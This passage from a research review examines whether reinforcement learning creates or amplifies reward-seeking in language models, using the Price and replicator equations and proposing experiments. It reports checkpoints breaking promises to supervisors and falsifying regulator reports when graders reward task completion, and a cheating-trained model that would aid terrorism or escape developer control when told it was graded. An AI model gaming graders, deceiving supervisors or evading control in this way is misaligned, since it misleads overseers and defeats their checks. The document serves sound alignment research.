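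The researchers also tested situations where honesty conflicts with finishing a task. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can complete its assignment only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
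| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint therefore kept its promises when the documents described a grader that rewards doing so, even though they also described leaders who cared more about finishing. A second test, about falsifying a report to regulators, gave a similar result. None of the other explanations Højmark and colleagues considered, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, accounted for the change.

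The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the o3 run may have been unusual.

### How RL spreads a trait

Reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning (RL) even if it isn't explicitly rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

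A separate derivation by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, shows how a trait can spread without any reward of its own. Let s be a score for how strongly an attempt shows a trait, and let T be the model's average score. A training step multiplies the probability of each attempt by some factor w, which averages 1 because probabilities must still add up to 1. The change in the average is then

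ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

This is the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to describe evolution. The second term covers cases where the same attempt gets a different score after the update. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. That leaves the covariance, which is positive whenever attempts with the trait gain more probability than average.

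Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and a training step makes those attempts 1.5 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.05, so the rate rises to 15%. The rise is the same whether thinking about the grader helped those attempts succeed or is merely common in long, careful attempts that succeed for other reasons.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Training lasted 100 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 questions per step, so the rewards supplied at most 12,800 bits. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation's estimates closely tracked the change.

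The equation explains a change after the fact. To predict one, researchers also have to know how training will change w, and *Physics of RL* gives a simplified model of that. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. The heart of the model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary theory,

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀),

where q is the share of attempts with such reasoning, r₁ their average reward and r₀ the average reward of the rest. If the difference in reward is constant, the log-odds of q rise in a straight line, so a habit that starts at one in a million takes only about twice as long to become common as one that starts at one in a thousand.

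In practice the difference shrinks because the model also learns direct methods for each environment. Once it can solve a task without thinking about the grader, such thinking gives no further advantage and stops becoming more common. More environments favor this general habit if practice in one environment strengthens it in the others. In simulations, the rarer the habit was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to prevail over direct methods, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. These results assume that thinking about reward helps at first and carries over between environments at least as well as direct methods do. A commenter on the post objected that the analysis ignores the extra reasoning this habit requires, which might not be worthwhile if the model needs the direct skill anyway.

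### New or amplified?

According to the Price equation, selection can only act on a trait that some attempts already show. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. When none of the 8,192 prompt-action combinations showed the trait, its rate couldn't change.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so RL could in principle amplify any behavior. The useful question is how probable reward-seeking was before RL began. The o3 results don't show this, because even the earliest checkpoint came from partway through the RL run. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of their attempts. Thinking about graders was therefore already common by the early checkpoint, but the expected reward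 had more influence on what the model did at the late one.

Pretraining could easily have supplied the concepts and skills behind reward hacking. People write at length about students who study only what is on the exam and employees who chase a bonus at their customers' expense, and AI researchers write about models that exploit their reward. But a model that can describe such a student doesn't necessarily search its own working folder for a grading script. RL may have combined existing pieces, such as the concept of a grader and the skill of guessing what examiners want, into a way of working that doesn't appear in any document. That would take fewer bits than building the pieces, but it would be more than selecting an existing character.

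Reward-seeking also spreads differently from emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable RL tasks it could find. The model cheated inventively on graded tasks, including new ones. When it saw no sign of a grader, it was as reliable as the ordinary version in refusing to help with terrorism or to escape its developers' control. When the researchers told it in a prompt that its answers would be graded, they could get it to do those things too. A generally malicious model would have misbehaved whether or not it expected to be graded.

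Other results are less clear-cut. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used RL alone to teach two open models to cheat on programming tasks. They report that the cheating carried over to tasks with a different structure and that both models sought reward more, but they found no severe misalignment elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found severe misalignment on some tests, though not consistently.

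The security-course control suggests one reason for the difference. If a model treats cheating as what its training tasks call for, cheating is weak evidence that it is a malicious character, just as flawed code is when a teacher requests it. On this account, both mechanisms operate on the same model. Examples select a character when they are much more typical of that character than of any other, and rewards strengthen a strategy in the situations where it earns them.

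### Experiments that could separate the two

The most direct test would apply the same RL to three models that differ only in their pretraining data. The first would train on everything, and the second on data filtered to remove text about graders, reward, gaming exams and AI systems that exploit their training. The third would train on data with the same amount of unrelated text removed, because losing any data can weaken a model. If RL creates the disposition to seek reward, the filtered model should acquire it about as fast as the others. If RL amplifies what pretraining taught, reward-seeking should appear later in the filtered model, or not at all. The replicator equation gives the size of the delay. If filtering lowers the starting rate of reward-seeking from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the log-odds start 4.6 lower, which takes about 460 more steps to make up at a constant advantage of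 0.01 per step.

This experiment would be difficult for two reasons. First, text about pleasing an examiner is so common that a filter strict enough to remove it all might also remove much of what the model needs to solve problems. Second, Højmark and colleagues' method would itself teach the filtered model what a grader is, so researchers would need a different measure, such as how often the model looks for the code that scores it.

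A version of this experiment that needs less compute adds text instead of removing it. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how researchers in Anthropic's fellows program fine-tuned two models on identical statements about which cheeses they liked. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first then favored pro-American policies, and the second favored accessible products in art and fashion. Nobody has tested this method with RL. Repeating it with identical RL tasks would show whether reward overrides the difference between the models or preserves it. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model would predict a mixture of the two, since it combines how strongly training favors a pattern with how likely the pattern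 was beforehand. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which RL strengthens whatever a model already tends to do.

Researchers could also test a single model by finding the activation directions that distinguish a late RL checkpoint when it sides with its grader, then adding them to the same model from before RL. If the earlier model began to look for its grader and act on what it found, the mechanism for doing so must have existed before RL, as it did for the malicious character. A failure would be harder to interpret, because RL might only have moved the representation to different directions.

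One could also train reward-seeking away and count how many graded attempts it takes to return. This count means little by itself, since training can hide a disposition without removing it. It should be compared with the number of attempts the same model needed to develop reward-seeking the first time, starting from a checkpoint with no RL.
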